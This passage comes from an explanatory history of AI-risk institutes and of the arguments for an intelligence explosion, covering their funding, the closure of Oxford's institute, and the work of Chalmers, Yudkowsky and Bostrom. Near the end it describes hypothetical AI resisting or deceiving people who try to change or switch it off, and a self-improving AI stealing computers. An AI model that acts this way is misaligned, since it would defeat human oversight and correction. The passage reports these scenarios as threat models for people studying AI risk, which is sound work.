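Some of those people were rich or about to become powerful. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised it too. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and two months later Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI. Ough raises the possibility that executives like Altman would have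 been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can measure that effect, but it would be awkward for Bostrom, who wanted people to be more careful.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, offered a milder criticism, telling Ough that Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that takes over the world in order to make paperclips, now looks dated because AI seems to be developing as many systems rather than a single one. But he thought it harsh to call the example a mistake, since Bostrom was writing before much of the technology existed. He also gave FHI credit for backing up its fame with serious research.

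FHI also employed one of the most thorough critics of the book's account, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology who had been there since 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that companies would mostly build AI services for particular tasks, because these suit ordinary engineering and business better than a machine pursuing its own goals. He thought people could then have most of the benefits of superintelligence with less of the danger. Karnofsky had made a similar distinction between tools and agents in 2012.

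### The freeze and the closure

FHI was cheap to run for its first ten years. The Oxford Martin School gave it about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were endangering the whole industry by relying on the same catastrophe models, and private donors gave about £760,000. FHI received much larger grants after *Superintelligence* was published. Its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Those two grants totalled more than three times what the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and the private donors had given in a decade.

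The second was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, but FHI never spent a large part of it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. Because staff were on short contracts, people kept leaving, and Bostrom could seldom replace them. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

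Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." He gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account, even though both the donor and the university had already approved it. Other staff thought the delays did harm. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that a donor offered money to extend it worldwide before the second wave. Kulveit said the university could not handle the grant, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

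People who had worked at FHI also blamed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed much of its administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's ideas, but told Bostrom that he delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant, but said it set FHI back by about a year once it reached the faculty. Sandberg concedes much of this in a section of the final report headed "Where we failed." He writes that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too big for them.

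On January 9, 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, because he had learned that Émile P. Torres, a supporter turned critic, was likely to publish it. In the email he had written that black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In an accompanying apology, Bostrom completely repudiated the email and blamed unequal access to education and health care for some differences in people's abilities. He also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres and others took both documents as evidence that concern for the far future rests on a form of eugenics, and some FHI staff also disliked the apology. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August it told him that it did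 not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on April 16, 2024. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. It had imposed the freeze more than two years before he published the email, so the controversy can't have started the conflict, though it must have left FHI with fewer allies. A commenter on the EA Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* had advised on a review of FHI's place in the university before the controversy, and recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional."

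Some outsiders thought Oxford was right. Another commenter in the same discussion felt that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, for example by proposing a national institute for biological security. Others replied that social scientists publish policy proposals all the time. *End of the Future of Humanity*, an obituary in Biopolitical Times, was far more hostile and described the ideas FHI promoted as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies." Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of its research was poor and perhaps even harmful. She thought FHI treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when it should have studied the people and institutions that produce all of them. She also found Bostrom's stubbornness better suited to a philosopher than to the head of an institute with political problems to solve.

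FHI's administrators and its critics described much the same conflict from two sides. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes one description that compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where colorful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. FHI's worst trouble came after the funding and the hiring, which fits the comparison.

Most of FHI's people stayed in the field. By 2025 Toby Ord, one of its senior philosophers, had joined Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit independent of the university that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which was originally part of FHI, has continued since FHI closed, and Bostrom works under the name Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

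### Cambridge, Berkeley and AI Impacts

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge began with a conversation about AI in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. Huw Price, who was about to become a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, was sharing the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had supported the Singularity Institute. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to worry about AI. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three agreed to set up a centre. Under Rees's influence, it soon took on engineered organisms and climate change as well. Price said they had filled the advisory board with very eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, "to counter any perception of flakiness."

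For its first few years CSER was mostly a website and a list of names. Tallinn gave the initial money. FHI lent a manager and helped CSER apply to the European Research Council for a five-year program, as its acting manager reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The application passed two rounds, and the manager hoped to hire a full team in the spring of 2014, but the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015.

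CSER works on four areas, according to its *About us*: AI, biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. It has spent much of its effort on bringing people together, and has held more than thirty workshops on subjects as different as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, a method of spreading a gene through a wild population. At one early seminar, an epidemiologist and a biologist debated whether scientists should make bird flu transmissible between mammals.

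In 2016 CSER launched a second Cambridge center devoted to AI alone, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The new center studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, including the systems people already use. As of 2026, both centers are part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also teaches postgraduates. Oxford's existential risk center, by contrast, has closed.

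Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. He had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so other researchers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. His center worked largely on how a machine can learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In one project, a program inferred people's preferences from the state of a room. If a vase stands unbroken where people often walk, they have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The center published in the main AI conferences and trained doctoral students, which MIRI did not do. It spent about $2 million in 2019, a third of what MIRI spent that year, and it remains a research group at Berkeley.

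AI Impacts was the smallest of these organizations. Its founder, Katja Grace, collects evidence on questions such as how quickly AI is improving and how often other technologies have made sudden leaps. Ough traces the project to her work at FHI, though by 2015 she was running it from MIRI's offices in Berkeley. AI Impacts is best known for large surveys of AI researchers. Grace carried out the first with colleagues at FHI, and she and her colleagues published the results of another in 2024.

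### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. It was never part of a university. In early January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers from companies and universities to Puerto Rico to meet people who had been worrying about superintelligence. FLI did not invite journalists. CSER helped organize the meeting, and several people from FHI attended.

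The meeting led to an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Russell, Hawking, Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. They did not predict an intelligence explosion or ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain how Musk and LeCun could sign the same text. A longer list of research priorities accompanying the letter covered unemployment, autonomous weapons, software errors and, near the end, the possibility of rapid self-improvement. It mentioned that an earlier panel of AI scientists had been skeptical of an intelligence explosion but had still wanted more research on controlling complex systems.

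Musk promised $10 million for such research a few days after the letter appeared. FLI invited proposals and received about three hundred. In July 2015 it chose thirty-seven projects and gave them about $7 million, including some money from Open Philanthropy. Most of the projects had little to do with a singularity:

- Several teams, among them Russell's, worked on machines that learn people's preferences from their behavior.
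- A group at Carnegie Mellon University studied how AI systems could explain their decisions.
- Others looked at the effects of AI on the economy and at human control of weapons.
- MIRI received $250,000 for its mathematical work on superintelligent systems.
- The largest grant, $1.5 million, paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy under Bostrom.

FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, according to Sandberg, which was about a quarter of the round. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. In 2018 FLI gave about $2 million more to ten projects specifically on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

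FLI held its next big meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The participants discussed a long list of proposed AI principles, and FLI kept the twenty-three that at least 90% of them supported. Under one principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures." Probably no large group of AI researchers had endorsed a more direct statement on Good's idea before. But the principle does not define strict measures or specify who would check that a company had taken them, and it applies only if somebody builds such a system. Under another principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is no consensus.

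FLI later moved from funding research to campaigning. In March 2023 it published a letter calling on all laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. As of 2026 FLI has more than thirty-five full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although MIRI is fourteen years older. In September 2026 it cosponsored a meeting in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Florida's government has enlisted it to train crisis counselors to help people harmed by AI companions.

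### How much depended on an explosion

None of these bodies was as committed to the idea of an intelligence explosion as the early Singularity Institute. Bostrom came closest, writing in *Superintelligence* that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive. But FHI had no common view, since Drexler disagreed with much of that picture and Hanson, a research associate there, had been arguing against a sudden takeoff since the 1990s. Russell took the possibility seriously in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* because an explosion would leave no time to solve the control problem afterward, but his own research would be just as necessary if machines improved slowly.

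In 2018 Grace's group, AI Impacts, reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump in progress around the arrival of human-level AI. It found none of them convincing but did not rule out a jump. CSER brought together people with different views on AI's progress. Its first executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, said in 2015 that some leading developers expected human-level AI within thirty or forty years and others within three hundred, a disagreement he found fascinating. The Asilomar principles also allowed for disagreement, since someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 1% chance and someone who gave it 90% could both agree that it would call for strict controls.

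These views and each institute's setting shaped the work it did. FHI mostly produced concepts, books and policy papers, and Russell's center produced technical papers on machine learning. CSER and FLI had the most influence through the meetings they organized. MIRI's mathematics was the only large research program in the group that made little sense unless somebody was going to build a superintelligence.

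### A small number of donors

Several of these institutes shared founders and donors. Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI and gave money to MIRI. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, CSER had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money. Open Philanthropy supported FHI, MIRI, AI Impacts and Russell's center, which received about $5.6 million from it at the start. It also contributed to the grants that FLI awarded in 2015. FLI became a large donor itself after Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency nominally worth more than $600 million in 2021. It helps fund the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, according to the American Institute of Physics.

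The field was small enough for a few people to matter a great deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Ord estimated total spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million.

Critics argue that such donors shaped what people studied and what they felt free to say. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, made this case and argued that the study of existential risk had adopted the values of a small, unrepresentative group who hoped for a technological utopia and counted its loss as a catastrophe. Cremer reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish because they might lose funding. In the critics' view, AI received so much attention partly because it worried people who had made their fortunes in software.

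One reply is that researchers who depend on ordinary academic funding also have to please their funders. FHI did its least relevant work when it was poorest, and Sandberg says that Open Philanthropy's money, which came with few conditions, left the institute free to choose its own subjects. The dates partly support him. Bostrom turned to AI between 2009 and 2011, years before Musk or Open Philanthropy gave FHI anything, so those donors did not choose the subject for him. Their funding did not secure agreement either. Drexler published his attack on the usual picture of superintelligence a year after the largest grant, and Open Philanthropy kept supporting MIRI even though its own reviewers were mostly unimpressed.

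Those examples don't fully answer the charge, because donors can shape a field without telling anybody what to write. They decide which groups grow, and people who want a job in the field can see which opinions its employers hold. FHI grew to about forty staff largely because a single foundation liked its work, and nobody gave comparable sums to the kind of research on institutions that Cremer wanted. The Leverhulme Centre is the best counterexample here, since most of its money came from a charity with no stake in the debate about superintelligence. It has also focused the most on the AI that people already use.

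## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good argued for an explosion in a single paragraph, and Hanson complained in 1998 that Vinge supported his claims about its speed mostly by analogy. Between 2010 and 2014 three writers tried to make the argument more rigorous. The philosopher David Chalmers broke it into premises, Yudkowsky looked for evidence about how much one improvement in intelligence helps with the next, and Bostrom proposed a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff.

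### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. He gave a talk on the singularity at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and thought it a shame that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong:

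1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be "AI++", or superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most enthusiasts expected. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

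Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from creating other intelligent systems when they already have the ability to do so, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, so the condition doesn't make the argument true by definition.

Chalmers had two reasons to expect AI. The first was whole brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like the original will be AI. He measured intelligence by behavior alone, so his argument is unaffected by Searle's objection that a simulated brain might not understand anything. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no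 ordinary computer can reproduce, but in that case engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical, which nobody can copy, helps control what people do. Chalmers thought the evidence was against this but did not consider the matter settled.

Chalmers's other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence appears on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did. Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined this problem and found some evidence that intelligence is not so rare, such as its separate evolution in octopuses. In his 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave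 the argument from evolution a secondary role.

To get from AI to AI+, people need what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because programmers can improve the learning algorithm or let it run for longer. Brain emulation is not extendible, because a more accurate copy is only closer to the original brain. The emulation argument, which best supports the arrival of AI, is therefore the least helpful for getting beyond it. Chalmers replied that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method.

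Good's argument supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers and can use that advantage to design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If each successor can do the same, the forty-ninth generation will be superintelligent, defined here as having at least a hundred times human intelligence. This depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of machine, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

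Without the thesis, the gains could shrink with each generation. If they are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and continue to halve, even an infinite number of generations will end up only about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers doubted that returns would diminish like this, because small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing had years of training and could build on other people's mathematics, and the comparison picks out a famous success after the event. It also shows that a cleverer person can design better machines, not that they can design cleverer designers.

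### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to an explosion into three kinds. *Structural obstacles* concern intelligence itself. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement might make less difference than the last. He found it hard to believe that evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit. He took diminishing returns more seriously, but thought that even a modest rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

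A *correlation obstacle* would arise if machines became better and better at designing machines but not at anything else that people care about. Chalmers noted that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability, G, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and another, H, that rises along with G. For instance, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If programs write programs that are better at programming, programming skill will explode, but scientific reasoning will explode only if the two are connected. Chalmers expected enough connections between abilities to make an explosion interesting. Some might be indirect, since a brilliant programmer with no gift for science might still write a program that is good at it.

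*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters: disasters, shortages of energy or money, and a lack of will. Chalmers considered these the most serious obstacles, especially the lack of will. People might ban the research, or the machines might decide that creating their own replacements was not in their interest, as Good had feared in 1962. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because it would make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first.

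### Pigliucci and the symposium

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of Chalmers's argument in a talk at the City University of New York and thought it gave philosophy a bad name. In a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and gave no positive reasons for his premises. He also thought that the mention of defeaters reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless it turns out not to be. He objected to extrapolating from computing power because, he said, machines had become much faster without becoming intelligent.

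The published paper answers most of these complaints. In it, Chalmers defines the three terms, argues for each premise and limits what can count as a defeater. He also says that extrapolating from hardware is a poor guide, because the main difficulty is finding the right software. Pigliucci's doubt about measurement is harder to answer. Chalmers admits that an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase counts as a single step. He therefore requires a scale that fits ordinary judgments about who is more intelligent. But those judgments come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they offer little guidance about what "a hundred times human intelligence" would mean.

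The paper also led to a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), its guest editor, writes that he and Chalmers agreed on the idea at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson. Philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and others contributed twenty-six articles over two issues. By Chalmers's count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven addressed his premises in detail.

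Several skeptics argued that machines would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could supply a body and a society of other machines, and that his argument works just as well for understanding as for intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too human-centered. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still measure something people care about. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, one that can compute things no ordinary computer can. But mice and Einstein might both belong to the ordinary class, in which case a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it.

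The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit. Chalmers replied that this overlooked his definitions, under which each generation has to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but McDermott could still say that after a certain point no machine will be able to create a successor that much better. Chalmers recognized that the argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. Awret reports that one of them, Igor Aleksander, did raise the possibility of diminishing returns in design. Ten years after the symposium, Thorstad (2022) directed his main criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* at the growth assumptions of Chalmers and Bostrom.

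A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered one of the best tests of the thesis. A "superteacher" would be someone who can teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion." This argument has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers thought the likely flaw was that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because the pupils' brains have limited capacity. A believer in the intelligence explosion can reply that engineers, unlike teachers, can enlarge the brain they are working on. The comparison shows that Good's argument depends on some such fact about machines, not on its logical form alone.

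### The speed explosion

Machines might also improve by becoming faster without becoming any cleverer. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this process in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version of it in 1996. Suppose that human designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines of human ability then take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so two years of work by their own clock takes one year by everyone else's. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

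2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the four years are almost over. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, two minutes remain, and the next doubling takes one minute. Mathematically, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Chalmers added that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite at the same moment. Physical limits would prevent that, but he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them.

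The argument depends on the assumption that every doubling takes two years of the designers' own time, however many doublings have gone before. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thinking as the last, the designers think twice as fast but have twice as much to do, so every doubling takes two calendar years and there is no explosion. If each takes one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the series adds up to eight years instead of four. An explosion can therefore still happen if doublings get harder, but only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the designers' speed.

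The arithmetic also assumes that design consists entirely of thought. If each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however fast the designers think, no doubling can take less than three months. Speed would still grow about sixteenfold a year, but it would never become infinite. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected more generally that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking.

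Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who took part in the symposium and thinks a singularity is near, asked whether a speed explosion would be an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* he imagined a society of machine minds in a virtual world. If the minds and their world all speed up together, nobody inside notices, and each mind achieves as much in a year of its own time as it did before. Outsiders might not notice either, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concluded that the idea of an intelligence explosion needs a better definition of intelligence.

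In his reply, Chalmers granted that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thought it would stand above humans as humans stand above dogs, even if its ideas were no better than the geniuses' ideas. But he expected insiders to notice an explosion, since some processes in their world would probably not speed up and better algorithms would make a difference in kind. Hutter's point still matters because the four-year calculation is about speed, so it is not evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is about how well machines design.

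### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky no longer relies on the speed explosion. He points out that humans dominate the planet even though other species have faster neurons, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He also thinks the process could start with something far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. What he calls a *seed AI* could be well below the human level in most ways, as long as it was good enough at redesigning itself that each round of changes led to another.

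In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the main question as the return on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He described three possibilities using the multiplier k from his comparison with nuclear fission. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, the result resembles the growth of the world economy, only faster, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is quick, there is an intelligence explosion.

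The speed of each round matters as much as k. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its k was only 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to control it. The reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, as the products of fission break down. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would improve slowly, like Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can rewrite its own code, or rent or steal more computers, to behave more like a bomb.

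The case that an intelligence explosion would fizzle is that most hard problems need exponentially more work for each equal step forward. If work w brings a return of only log(w), reinvesting the return achieves almost nothing. For example, using natural logarithms, a thousand units of work would return 6.908. Adding that to the original thousand would raise the return to 6.915, and further rounds would leave it there.

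Yudkowsky's main evidence that an intelligence explosion would not fizzle out is human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each advance in the brains of human ancestors should have taken far longer than the one before. Yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Natural selection produced these improvements through random mutation, unguided by any understanding of the brain.

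Natural selection worked on the brain from outside and did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. Yudkowsky argues that if this steady pressure produced steady gains, a mind that improves itself should make faster and faster gains, because each one increases its ability to make the next. People have invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He therefore expects any self-improving machine either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively, with few cases in between. A machine that contributed to its own improvement at a moderate pace for years would count against this prediction.

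The fossil evidence seems to rule out the most pessimistic views, on which every small gain in intelligence needs a huge increase in hardware, but it is much weaker as evidence for an explosion. Yudkowsky admits that the trend is hard to quantify, that natural selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, and that the problems facing evolution and AI engineers almost certainly differ. The record also ends at the human level. He knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above that point. He also thinks human minds have a lot of room for improvement, since most people cannot even multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, though this does not show how hard the improvements are to find.

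His best-known argument is that people judge intelligence on too narrow a scale, and tend to put a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, let alone all possible minds, the two are almost at the same point. A machine that advanced steadily along this wider scale would seem stupid for years, then pass from below the idiot to above Einstein in perhaps a month. This would look like an explosion even if the machine had not sped up at all. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people would be surprised, but any actual acceleration would still have to come from self-improvement.

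### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom brought these considerations together in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom did not say how to measure either, so the formula serves mainly to separate the question of how much effort there will be from the question of how much it will achieve.

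Effort should rise once AI reaches the human level, because success attracts money and talent. At some point the system reaches what he called the *crossover*, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. From then on, effort grows with the system's intelligence, and whether there is an explosion depends on recalcitrance, as the table below shows. The table assumes that the machine does all the work, and that the amount it does is proportional to its intelligence. It also assumes that the machine starts at the human level and initially improves at a rate that would double its intelligence in a year if the rate stayed constant.

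| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence | Time to reach 100 times the human level |
|---|---|---|
| halves | infinite after one year | just under 1 year |
| stays the same | exponential | 4.6 years |
| doubles | steady, with no acceleration | 99 years |
| quadruples | slower and slower | about 5,000 years |

The speed explosion belongs in the top row, because each doubling is a bigger step than the last and yet takes no more work.

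Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might well be low around the human level. If programmers lacked only one key insight, finding it could take a machine straight from below the human level to far above it. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project might also multiply its computing power just by buying more hardware. Brain emulations would be very hard to create because they require scanning a brain in detail, but once one existed, improving it would be a software problem. He was less hopeful about enhancing human intelligence, because better diet and education have already achieved most of what they can in rich countries, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up.

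In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used the formula to argue for the opposite conclusion. He showed that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear and there is no explosion. He was wrong to say that Bostrom had never mentioned rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom wrote that people often make the easiest improvements first. Benthall also gave a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise. An intelligent system has to make good predictions, and he listed four ways to improve them: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better starting assumptions and better data. Calculation can't be more than perfectly accurate, its speed depends on the hardware, and a system has no intelligent way to choose better assumptions before it has seen any evidence. Better data have to come from the outside world. A machine that only rewrites its own code will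 therefore reach a limit. That seems right, but the limit could be far above the human level, and a machine could also acquire hardware and data.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led an online reading group on the book, reconstructed Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) and said she did not think it held. Her main doubt was about the time before the crossover. The crossover has to be close unless ordinary effort is already producing explosive growth by then, and she found it hard to see how one project could come to supply most of its own inputs. She used Google as an example. If its engineers make the search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time. Feedback on that scale takes a very long time to matter. Google would need to improve nearly everything its employees do before its own products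 became the main source of its progress.

One participant in the discussion asked why a machine that could read at superhuman speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level, since developers would surely use any easy source of improvement as soon as they could. This has turned out to be a good objection to the Library of Congress example, because today's language models read a vast amount of text while they are still learning to do anything useful.

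Others questioned whether more effort would achieve much. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and the rate of progress. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a favorable review of the book, cites her finding and a doubt raised by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio thought that exponentially growing complexity might one day limit AI. He suggested that human intelligence may face the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that an explosion was worth serious research but had not settled the matter.

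Bostrom himself was more confident. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. He conceded that nothing in history has changed the world as quickly as a moderate or fast takeoff would, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades. He still thought a slow takeoff improbable, because the effort put into improving the machine would rise steeply and further improvements might become easier. The three kinds of takeoff differ most in how much time they leave for a response. In a moderate takeoff, workers who had lost their jobs to machines might protest, governments might bring in new taxes or benefits, and small groups might try to seize power. In a fast one, hardly anyone outside the project would learn what was happening before it was over, so any precautions would have to be in place beforehand.

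## Why the institutes thought an explosion would be dangerous

If a takeoff could be over before outsiders noticed it, the result would depend on what the machine was trying to do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, summarized MIRI's argument that the machine's goal would probably put it at odds with people. People dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a far more intelligent machine could come to dominate people. It would not automatically have a human sense of fairness or compassion. More resources would almost certainly help it achieve its goal, whatever that was, and people are already using the nearest ones. People might also try to change the machine or switch it off, which would give it a reason to deceive or resist them.

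### Any goal with any intelligence

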